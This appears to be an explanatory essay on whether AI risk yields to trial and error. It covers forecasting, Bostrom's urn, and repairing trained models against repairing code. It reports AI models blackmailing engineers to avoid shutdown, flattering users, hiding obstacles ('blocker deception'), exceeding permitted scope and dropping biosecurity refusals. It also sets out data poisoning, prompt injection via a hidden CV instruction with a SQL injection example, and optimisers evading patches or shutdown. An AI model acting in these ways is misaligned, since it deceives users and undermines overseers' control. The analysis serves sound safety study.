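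Optimists might reply that they claim only that people will keep the harm tolerable. More past cases bear on that claim, but not all of them are successes. Of the five hazards compared earlier, antibiotic resistance is still out of control. With one failure in five cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of failure in the next case at 2/7, or 29 percent. Counting the century it took to remove lead from petrol as a second failure raises the estimate to 3/7, or 43 percent. Five hand-picked cases cannot support either estimate, but they show how much the result depends on the definition of failure.

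### Two hypotheses that predict the same record

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Take the hypotheses "AI yields to trial and error" and "AI does not". The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if AI yields) / (probability of the evidence if it does not).

People brought computer viruses under control and made aircraft safe, and they could have done both even if trial and error does not work for AI. Programmers could still have captured worms and taken them apart, and investigators could still have put a Comet fuselage in a water tank. This record is therefore about as probable whether or not trial and error works for AI. If its probability is 90 percent in both cases, the record gives no reason to change one's mind. If its probability is 90 percent when trial and error works for AI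 and 80 percent when it does not, someone who began 50 percent confident that it works ends at about 53 percent.

The optimist's best reply is that the record is also evidence of a general human ability to notice problems and deal with them. Humans responded to viruses, crashes and the ozone hole, and they will respond to AI with much the same institutions. On this view, that ability makes success with AI more likely.

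This reply is sound as far as it goes, and an illustrative calculation shows how far that is. Suppose that the general capacity is either strong or weak, with even odds at the start. A strong capacity would produce a record like the actual one with probability 80 percent, and a weak one with probability 20 percent. The record then raises confidence in a strong capacity from 50 to 80 percent. Suppose also that AI yields to trial and error with probability 70 percent if the capacity is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. Confidence that AI yields rises from 50 percent to

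0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent.

That is a real gain, but with these numbers no record could raise the estimate above 70 percent, because even certainty that people are good at responding leaves open whether AI is a problem their responses can solve. Further past successes would therefore add less and less. An optimist who wants a higher figure has to make an argument about AI, namely that a strong capacity to respond almost guarantees success with it. A pessimist still has to explain why people who dealt with so many dangers would fail at this one.

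Failures such as leaded petrol and antibiotic resistance are also evidence. They count against a strong general capacity to solve problems, or at least suggest that it works poorly in some conditions.

### How the cases reach the list

People who collect examples of solved problems choose them because they were solved. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates the trouble with this kind of selection. David finds ten people aged a hundred who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he chose people who were still alive. If he had picked the ten at random when they were young and all of them had reached a hundred, he would have good evidence that the diet is healthy.

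A list of solved hazards resembles David's first group. To get something like the second, a historian could list the technological dangers that informed people were warning about in, say, 1970, and find out what became of each one. Such a study could also help the optimists, because writers on AI risk have their own reasons to remember asbestos and leaded petrol, while people tend to forget dangers that faded without much effort.

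Extinction raises a stranger problem, because nobody could find a past human extinction in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the catastrophes that would destroy their observers. In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Each period then has three possible outcomes:

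- No eruption, with a probability of 50 percent.
- An eruption that people survive, with a probability of 5 percent.
- An eruption that kills everyone, with a probability of 45 percent.

Survivors can have only two kinds of period in their past: those with no eruption and those with an eruption they survived. They will typically find eruptions in 5 out of every 55 periods, or one in eleven, while the true chance is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

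Thomas accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5, because their survival is also evidence. Life would survive 20 periods about six times in a million if the chance of an eruption were 50 percent, and 18 percent of the time if it were one in eleven. Long survival is therefore evidence for the lower chance, and in Thomas's analysis this exactly cancels the bias. Survivors who observe a frequency of one in eleven should believe the true chance is close to one in eleven.

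Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's geology. No eruption on Earth could have killed her, so she could have studied Earth whatever its history, and she can estimate the chance of eruptions in the ordinary way. A human with the same geological data has the same evidence and should reach the same estimate. Part of the argument depends on how people should reason when the number of observers depends on chance, and Thomas expects other philosophers to dispute that part. But it is hard to reject his basic objection that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could easily have had different evidence.

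If Thomas is right, the record of survival needs no special correction, and for natural hazards it is reassuring. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years. He works through an earlier estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, in which that record supports a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000. Dangerous technologies have much shorter records. The first nuclear test was in 1945. Even if the risk were the same every year, 81 years without a civilisation-ending war would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only annual risks above about 3.6 percent.

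### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, a picture in which a clean record offers little comfort. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, but they cannot put a ball back, because nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

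Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They turned out to need materials that are rare and very hard to produce, but physicists could not have known this before they did the research. Had there been an easy way to make a bomb from common materials, any small group could have destroyed a city. Experts can also misjudge a technology before it is built. Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and knew explosives well, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so the cost of energy is not what has kept bombs out of most people's reach.

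Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at stopping individuals from doing harm and at acting together.

The earlier arithmetic also applies to the urn. Suppose people have drawn 1,000 balls and none was black. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next ball is black is about one in a thousand, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next thousand draws is about one half. A clean record is therefore good evidence that the next ball will not be black, but poor evidence that an equally long run of draws will contain no black balls.

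One objection to picturing invention as a random draw is that inventors choose where to look. Nielsen points out that dangerous weapons rarely come about by chance and usually result from a search guided by better understanding. This weakens the reassuring thought that if some simple process could wreck the planet, it would already have happened naturally. Natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the subject can look in the right place. Directed search also gives people some control over the order in which technologies arrive, and Bostrom recommends developing protective ones before dangerous ones.

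A ball's colour can also change. Nielsen notes that a germ's ability to cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, so a vaccine invented in time could turn a black ball grey. The metaphor also fits AI awkwardly because developers release AI in many successive versions and can examine each one before they build the next.

The most basic objection is that nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. Nielsen describes an opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with governments as weak as they are now. He leaves open which view is right, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that Bostrom is wrong. The urn shows that great danger could lie ahead despite a clean record, but it is not evidence that the danger exists.

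### What forecasters make of the record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. The participants worked together for several months and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other of much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and the chance of human extinction from AI at 3 percent. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent.

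To find out why, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for a smaller study in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held regular video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

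Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so these medians do not represent experts or superforecasters in general. The study is useful because it shows that the gap closed only a little, even though each side could explain the other's arguments well.

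The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median concerned participant 25 percent. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the expected gap between a typical sceptic's and a typical concerned participant's views on AI risk.

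Much of the remaining disagreement was about which past cases to compare AI with. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and one cited Y2K as a case where alarming theories came to little. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals to extinction. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared, a rare case of someone changing a forecast because of a base rate. Others in the group doubted that base rates were much use for something so new.

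The two sides also broke the problem down in opposite ways. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for everyone to die, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for people to survive. If each list had five independent steps with a 50 percent chance each, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 percent. The first approach would then put the chance of extinction at about 3 percent and the second at about 97 percent, mostly because they treat different outcomes as normal.

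Several sceptics relied on the optimist's reply about human capacity. One thought that people have a much stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the concerned group assumed. Events during the study gave this some support. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The two groups' forecasts were also closer over longer periods. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or severely reduce well-being within a thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 percent chance.

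Later results suggest that the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. By the time 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and again found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most.

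These errors weaken the assumption that AI will change the world slowly, but they do not show that the pessimists are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The more accurate forecasters also did not favor any particular view of the long-term risks. Reasoning from the past works well for most questions but worked badly for AI progress, and nobody yet knows how well it will work for AI risk.

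The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer estimates, from experts surveyed in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute asked for separate estimates under slow progress, in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. In September it added forecasts by four leading AI models, which its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares with the experts' overall figures.

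| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5 percent by 2100 is lower than the 12 percent from 2022, but the two panels had different members, so the drop may not mean that experts changed their minds. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 varied widely, from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The models were also trained on human writing about AI risk, so their forecasts are hardly an independent check on the human ones.

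Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that nobody can score a forecast of extinction by waiting to see what happens. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe those disasters and may learn something from them about larger ones. The 2026 survey included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters were more worried than experts on this question, giving a median probability of 70 percent by 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts.

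However, such an event might not settle the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would believe if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The median concerned participant, after about an hour's thought, would lower theirs to 17 percent, perhaps because deaths on that scale would force governments to act. Within the concerned group, answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

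## Can a fault in a trained model be fixed like a fault in code?

The argument from computer viruses also needs evidence about AI itself, including how its faults are repaired. To close the holes that Code Red and Slammer used, programmers found the mistake in each program and changed the code. AI developers correct faults too, sometimes within days, but they usually have no faulty line to change and cannot tell how widely a correction applies until they test it.

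### Repairing an ordinary program

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a customer who spent exactly £50 complains about a delivery charge. A programmer would normally take four steps:

1. She reproduces the fault. A test order for £50 brings up the charge, while one for £50.01 does not, which narrows the search.
2. She finds the line responsible. The program waives the charge if `total > 50`, so an order of exactly £50 misses out.
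3. She changes the line to `total >= 50`.
4. She tests that nothing else broke. She tries orders just below, at and just above £50, then runs the shop's whole collection of automatic tests. She also adds the £50 order to the collection, so that anyone who brings the fault back will find out.

The programmer can now explain why the charge appeared and why it will not appear again. She can also tell from the line itself that her change affects only orders of exactly £50.

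Many faults in real code are hard to trace. Some appear only when two events happen within the same thousandth of a second, and programmers may take months to reproduce them. In a large program, a change in one place can break a distant part that no test covers. But the instructions that produced the fault are in the code, and someone with enough patience can follow them.

### Repairing a trained model

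In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model with access to a company's email learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked to correct this behavior in its own model, Claude.

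The same model blackmailed the engineer in some runs and not in others, so reproducing the fault meant measuring how often it occurred. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

No line of code was at fault, so the researchers could not fix the problem by ordinary debugging. The software that runs a trained model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and it was doing so correctly. The researchers instead considered three possible causes in the model's training. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded bad behaviour by accident, training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They settled on the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations in which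 the model used no tools, whereas in the tests it could send emails and use other tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model reverted to what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. One clue was that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

The remedy was more training. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts each weight by a small amount:

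new weight = old weight − *η* × *g*

Here *g* measures how steeply the error rises as that weight increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nobody chooses which weights to change or reads them afterwards. Each weight affects many kinds of output, so a step that improves the model's answer about blackmail may also improve or worsen its answers about cooking or law.

Finally, the researchers repeated the original tests and added others unlike anything in the new training data. Kutasov and colleagues say this process is now standard at Anthropic. Developers guess at the cause of a fault, run experiments to check the guess, try remedies against a test they have kept separate, and apply the best remedy to a full-scale model while watching for side effects.

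Measuring a model's failure rate takes many more trials than checking a delivery charge. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without failing. At 95 percent confidence, that rules out only failure rates above 0.1 percent. If the model handled a million such situations a day, it could still fail up to a thousand times a day. Even that limit holds only if the situations people create resemble those in the test.

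### Five beliefs about bugs

People who know ordinary software tend to apply several beliefs about bugs to AI. These beliefs are roughly true of programs and misleading about trained models, though the difference is smaller than it first appears.

In ordinary software, a bug comes from a mistake in the code, though software can also have faults without mistakes, as Cohen's first virus showed. A trained model's faults mostly come from its training data, usually from the combined effect of a great many examples. FineWeb, a popular public collection of training text, has about 11 trillion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to finish it. But a small number of documents can also cause a fault. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could make models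 of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in their input.

Programmers can find many bugs by reading code, but nobody can read a model's weights and see why it blackmails people. Anthropic's researchers still reached a useful diagnosis by experiment, much as doctors can diagnose a disease without fully understanding its chemistry. Reading code also misses many faults. AI found hundreds more in Firefox after its developers had worked on the code for decades.

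A bug fixed in code should stay fixed, but old bugs do return, which is why the shop's programmer added the £50 order to her tests. AI developers can do the same with prompts, the text that people give a model. The programmer's test covers every order of £50, but a passing test on a model shows only that the behaviour has gone for the prompts tested. It is rather little evidence about prompts with slightly different wording, so the behaviour may return when someone rewords the prompt. It may also return in the next version of the model.

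A program ought to do the same thing each time it receives the same input. A model's answers vary mostly by choice, because AI companies usually add some randomness to how it picks words. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and still got 80 different answers, because the way a server groups requests slightly changes the arithmetic. After its engineers corrected this, all 1,000 answers were identical. Sensitivity to small changes in the input is harder to fix. An extra question mark can change a model's answer even if the model always answers identical inputs the same way.

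Finally, programmers can build a program from a customer's written description of what it should do. AI companies write specifications too, such as the long document Anthropic calls a constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, but they lack a dependable way to make a model behave as specified. Developers can aim for good English or working code, but they cannot guarantee that a model will never advise anyone to commit a crime. They sometimes learn of a model's ability only when a user discovers it after release. Most ordinary software also comes without guarantees, since engineers have mathematically proved only a few critical programs correct.

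*AI Is Not Software*, a 2024 essay, draws the stronger conclusion from such differences that a trained model belongs in a separate category from software, much like a wedding photograph that software stores and edits. Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that the weights are data, but that software still has to run them. Another argued that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. For example, a car's ordinary control software can monitor a trained vision model's confidence and brake when it drops. The author replied that the same engineering applies to factories and building projects, and that people using it still have to know how their particular components fail.

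### SQL injection and prompt injection

The limits of that approach show up clearly in two attacks with similar names. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website that looks up customers by name might build its command by joining pieces of text, with the visitor's typing placed between the quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

A malicious visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` in place of Smith. The command then becomes:

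`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

In this attack, called *SQL injection*, the visitor's first quotation mark closes the name early, and the rest of what they typed becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every customer, so the database returns all their records.

Programmers could try to block suspicious characters, but attackers would look for some that the filter missed. A *parameterised query* is a structural fix. The website first sends the command with a gap in it, `WHERE name = ?`, and the database interprets that command. The website then sends the visitor's text separately, as a value to look up, so nothing typed in that gap can alter the command. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody.

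*Prompt injection* is the corresponding attack on a language model. For example, a recruiter's system might add each applicant's CV to a prompt that instructs a model to score job applications. If an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate, the model may do so.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that programmers who treat the two attacks as alike will choose the wrong defences. A database processes commands and data in different ways, so a parameterised query can keep them apart. A language model receives one stream of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. When a recruiter uses a model to assess an applicant's CV, the recruiter's instructions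 and the CV go through the same calculation.

Developers can make attacks harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to give priority to the recruiter. But the model's tendency to ignore instructions in the CV is learned, and unusual wording may overcome it, whereas a parameterised query prevents the database from running the visitor's input as a command. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase the same instruction in endless ways. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

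That is a judgement about current language models, and nobody has proved that a different design could not do better. However, a model that strictly separated instructions from data would be less useful, because people often want a model to follow instructions that it finds in a document, such as a recipe or a manager's email.

David C recommends limiting the damage instead. He treats the model as a "confused deputy", which in security means a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. Ordinary software around the model should restrict those powers. One rule is that a model reading text from a stranger should have no more access than the stranger has. A model that reads emails from the public could then summarise them but not send out the company's files.

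Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, developed this idea into a full design in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden steps, such as sending private data to an address that appeared in a stranger's email. The system completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system.

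This comes close to a structural fix for the system, though the model inside it is as easy to fool as before. In the recruiter's case, it could stop a CV from making the system email other applicants' details to a stranger, but not from raising its own score, because the model has to read the CV to score it. Restricting a model's powers works best when the harm requires an action that the task does not, and helps much less when the harm lies in the model's judgement, which is often what people want the model for.

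Security researchers described SQL injection in the late 1990s, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. The structural fix, parameterised queries, worked after a decade of stolen data, although the flaw has not disappeared. In 2023 criminals used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, and this time they have no equivalent of parameterised queries to adopt.

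### Do corrections spread?

A patch for one buffer overflow doesn't fix any others. Further training changes the whole model, so it might correct many related faults at once, but it could also create new faults in behavior that nobody is testing. There are examples of both.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubtful plans. OpenAI first changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, then on 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It traced the flattery to several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes had weakened another reward that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers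 had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

Restoring an old version is the quickest way to repair a trained model, and it can be done without understanding the fault. But it brings back the old version's faults and discards any improvements from the update. It also requires an earlier version that is good enough to use.

The flattery came from training that covered all kinds of conversation. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that much narrower training can also have broad effects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with code that contained vulnerabilities, and didn't tell the user about them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about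 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

In their control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same code did not have this effect. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that secretly gives people faulty code, and not just how to write such code. If bad conduct in one area can spread to others, good conduct might spread as well. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found that a few hundred examples of harmless answers were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

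Kutasov and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether corrections spread to other situations. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 made-up cases that resembled the blackmail test and in which the assistant always behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then rewrote the assistant's answers to explain its ethical reasons as well, and later tried a quite different set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the assistant advised them.

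| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar cases, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a training set with 28 times as much text about cases like the test, even though the assistant in the advice examples never faced a choice itself. Training on cases like the test improved the test scores but did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better in those audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without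 that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

A fix that changes only how a model behaves on the test can be worse than none, because developers lose a warning sign while the underlying problem remains. Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after training it on cases similar to the test. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

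Those broader methods also included training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later rounds of training. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why these methods work. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they say the methods may work less well on more capable ones.

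Developers also cannot tell from a correction alone how far its effects will extend, because those effects depend on what the model has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each of two models on documents about a different specification, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A software patch, by contrast, does the same thing to every copy of a program.

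By OpenAI's account, its recent models have improved in some ways and got worse in another. OpenAI credits new safety training with making GPT-6 Astra much harder than its predecessor to *jailbreak*, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this fault as "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. Like the first response to the flattery in 2025, those instructions leave the model's weights unchanged.

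The new models also lost some of the earlier gain in resistance to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. On most alignment tests they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, sees the similar scores as falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the task harder as models improve. Six days later Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained that the new Astra had trouble working out what users wanted, a problem he had thought was over. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback on the model was negative.

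Outside testers caught another fault before release when SecureBio, a biological security organisation, asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for help with evading biological safety screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), this version rarely refused when tested without the separate filters that OpenAI runs alongside its models. Earlier models had refused in the same conditions. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and the updated version it received on 6 November refused every request in the test. Versions with all the filters running had refused throughout. The quick repair supports the optimists, but the case also supports pessimists who doubt that repairs last, because a behaviour that developers had trained into earlier models was missing from a later one.

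### What developers can do with a model's weights

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the optimists' case in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They compare AI with people and animals, which societies control with far cruder tools. Training a model is roughly like adjusting every connection in a person's brain towards better behaviour, which nobody can do. Developers can also see all of a model's weights, copy it, restore an earlier state and run it through the same situation thousands of times with small variations. The model remembers nothing of these trials unless developers let it. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent.

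Much of this is true, and it gives AI developers advantages that the defenders against computer viruses lacked. An antivirus analyst could take apart a captured worm but had no control over how its author wrote the next one, whereas an AI developer also makes the next model. When a test reveals a fault, the improvement can be large. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. With the usual safeguards switched off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. We can't tell from a perfect score on one test alone whether the correction was broad or as narrow as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the result shows that developers can turn a failure into a measurable target and reach it.

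A developer can also look at every number in a model's weights without understanding them, just as anyone can look at every letter in a book written in an unknown script. *Interpretability* research, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts do, could help developers locate a fault in a model as they would find the faulty line in a program. For years, most researchers thought that individual *neurons*, the small units in a model's network, each mixed several unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly understandable. He estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one openly available language model have a single main job, if a neuron's positive and negative signals count separately. Anthropic's researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes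 two unrelated concepts at once.

If these findings hold for other models, they remove one obstacle to understanding a network. Explaining why a model blackmailed someone would still require tracing how a very large number of neurons acted together. Researchers have done something similar in particular cases. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in models with emergent misalignment. Strengthening the pattern made a model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. This comes closer than retraining to finding the faulty part, although the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for and had deliberately caused it.

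In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less optimistic account of alignment training, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey probably knew of the newer methods, since *Teaching Claude Why* had come from the same company seven months earlier. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues reported that a few of the many sets of training examples they tried carried over well, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Lindsey's remark is a judgement in a note on research priorities, so it carries less weight than an experiment would, but it concerns the models Anthropic was building. Kutasov and colleagues had also warned that their audits could not rule out situations in which Claude would still choose to do serious harm.

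## Do fixes hold against a system that searches for ways round them?

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects AI alignment to work like aviation safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes him arguing that no grand theory explains why aeroplanes crash, and that engineers instead "patch little problems". Patches made flying safe partly because aeroplanes do not search for ways round them. If developers rule out one harmful plan, an optimiser will search for another way to reach its goal, which may be just as harmful.

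### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options and plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and take 100 points off the score of any plan in which the AI gives people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. When they ban a list of drugs, it starts developing one that is not on the list. When they ban drugging people by any means, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin themselves. After one more ban it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be over until the system becomes capable enough to think of altering people's brains so that they produce their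 own opiates.

In symbols, let *U*(*x*) be the score the system gives to a plan *x*, and let *X* be the plan with the highest score. The programmers add a penalty *P*(*x*), which is very large for every plan in a forbidden set *F* and zero for all others. The system now ranks plans by

*U*(*x*) − *P*(*x*),

and so it picks

*X*′ = the plan outside *F* with the highest *U*(*x*).

The penalty does not change the reason *X* scored well. If heroin scored well because it produces pleasure with little effort, other easy ways to produce pleasure still score well, and *X*′ is probably one of them. *X*′ is the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the plan an optimiser chooses when its preferred plan is forbidden. The two plans are often very similar.

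Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. First, the system has to search for plans that meet some criterion. Second, the domain has to be too rich for programmers to list every plan similar to a forbidden one. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a program that avoids the centre cannot find another square that works almost like it. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is a rich domain, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't have to patch a chess program's definition of winning.

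Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko is an early real example. It designed fleets for a wargame and won a national tournament in 1981 with a very odd one. The organisers then introduced rules that rewarded quick manoeuvring, and Eurisko won again the next year with another odd fleet. One of its tactics was to sink its own damaged ships because they slowed the others down.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes only move it somewhere else, and traces this resistance to two sources. One is that some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system can usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. If programmers penalise it for deleting its shutdown function, it can arrange to restart afterwards. If they penalise restarting too, it can build a second system to carry on the work.

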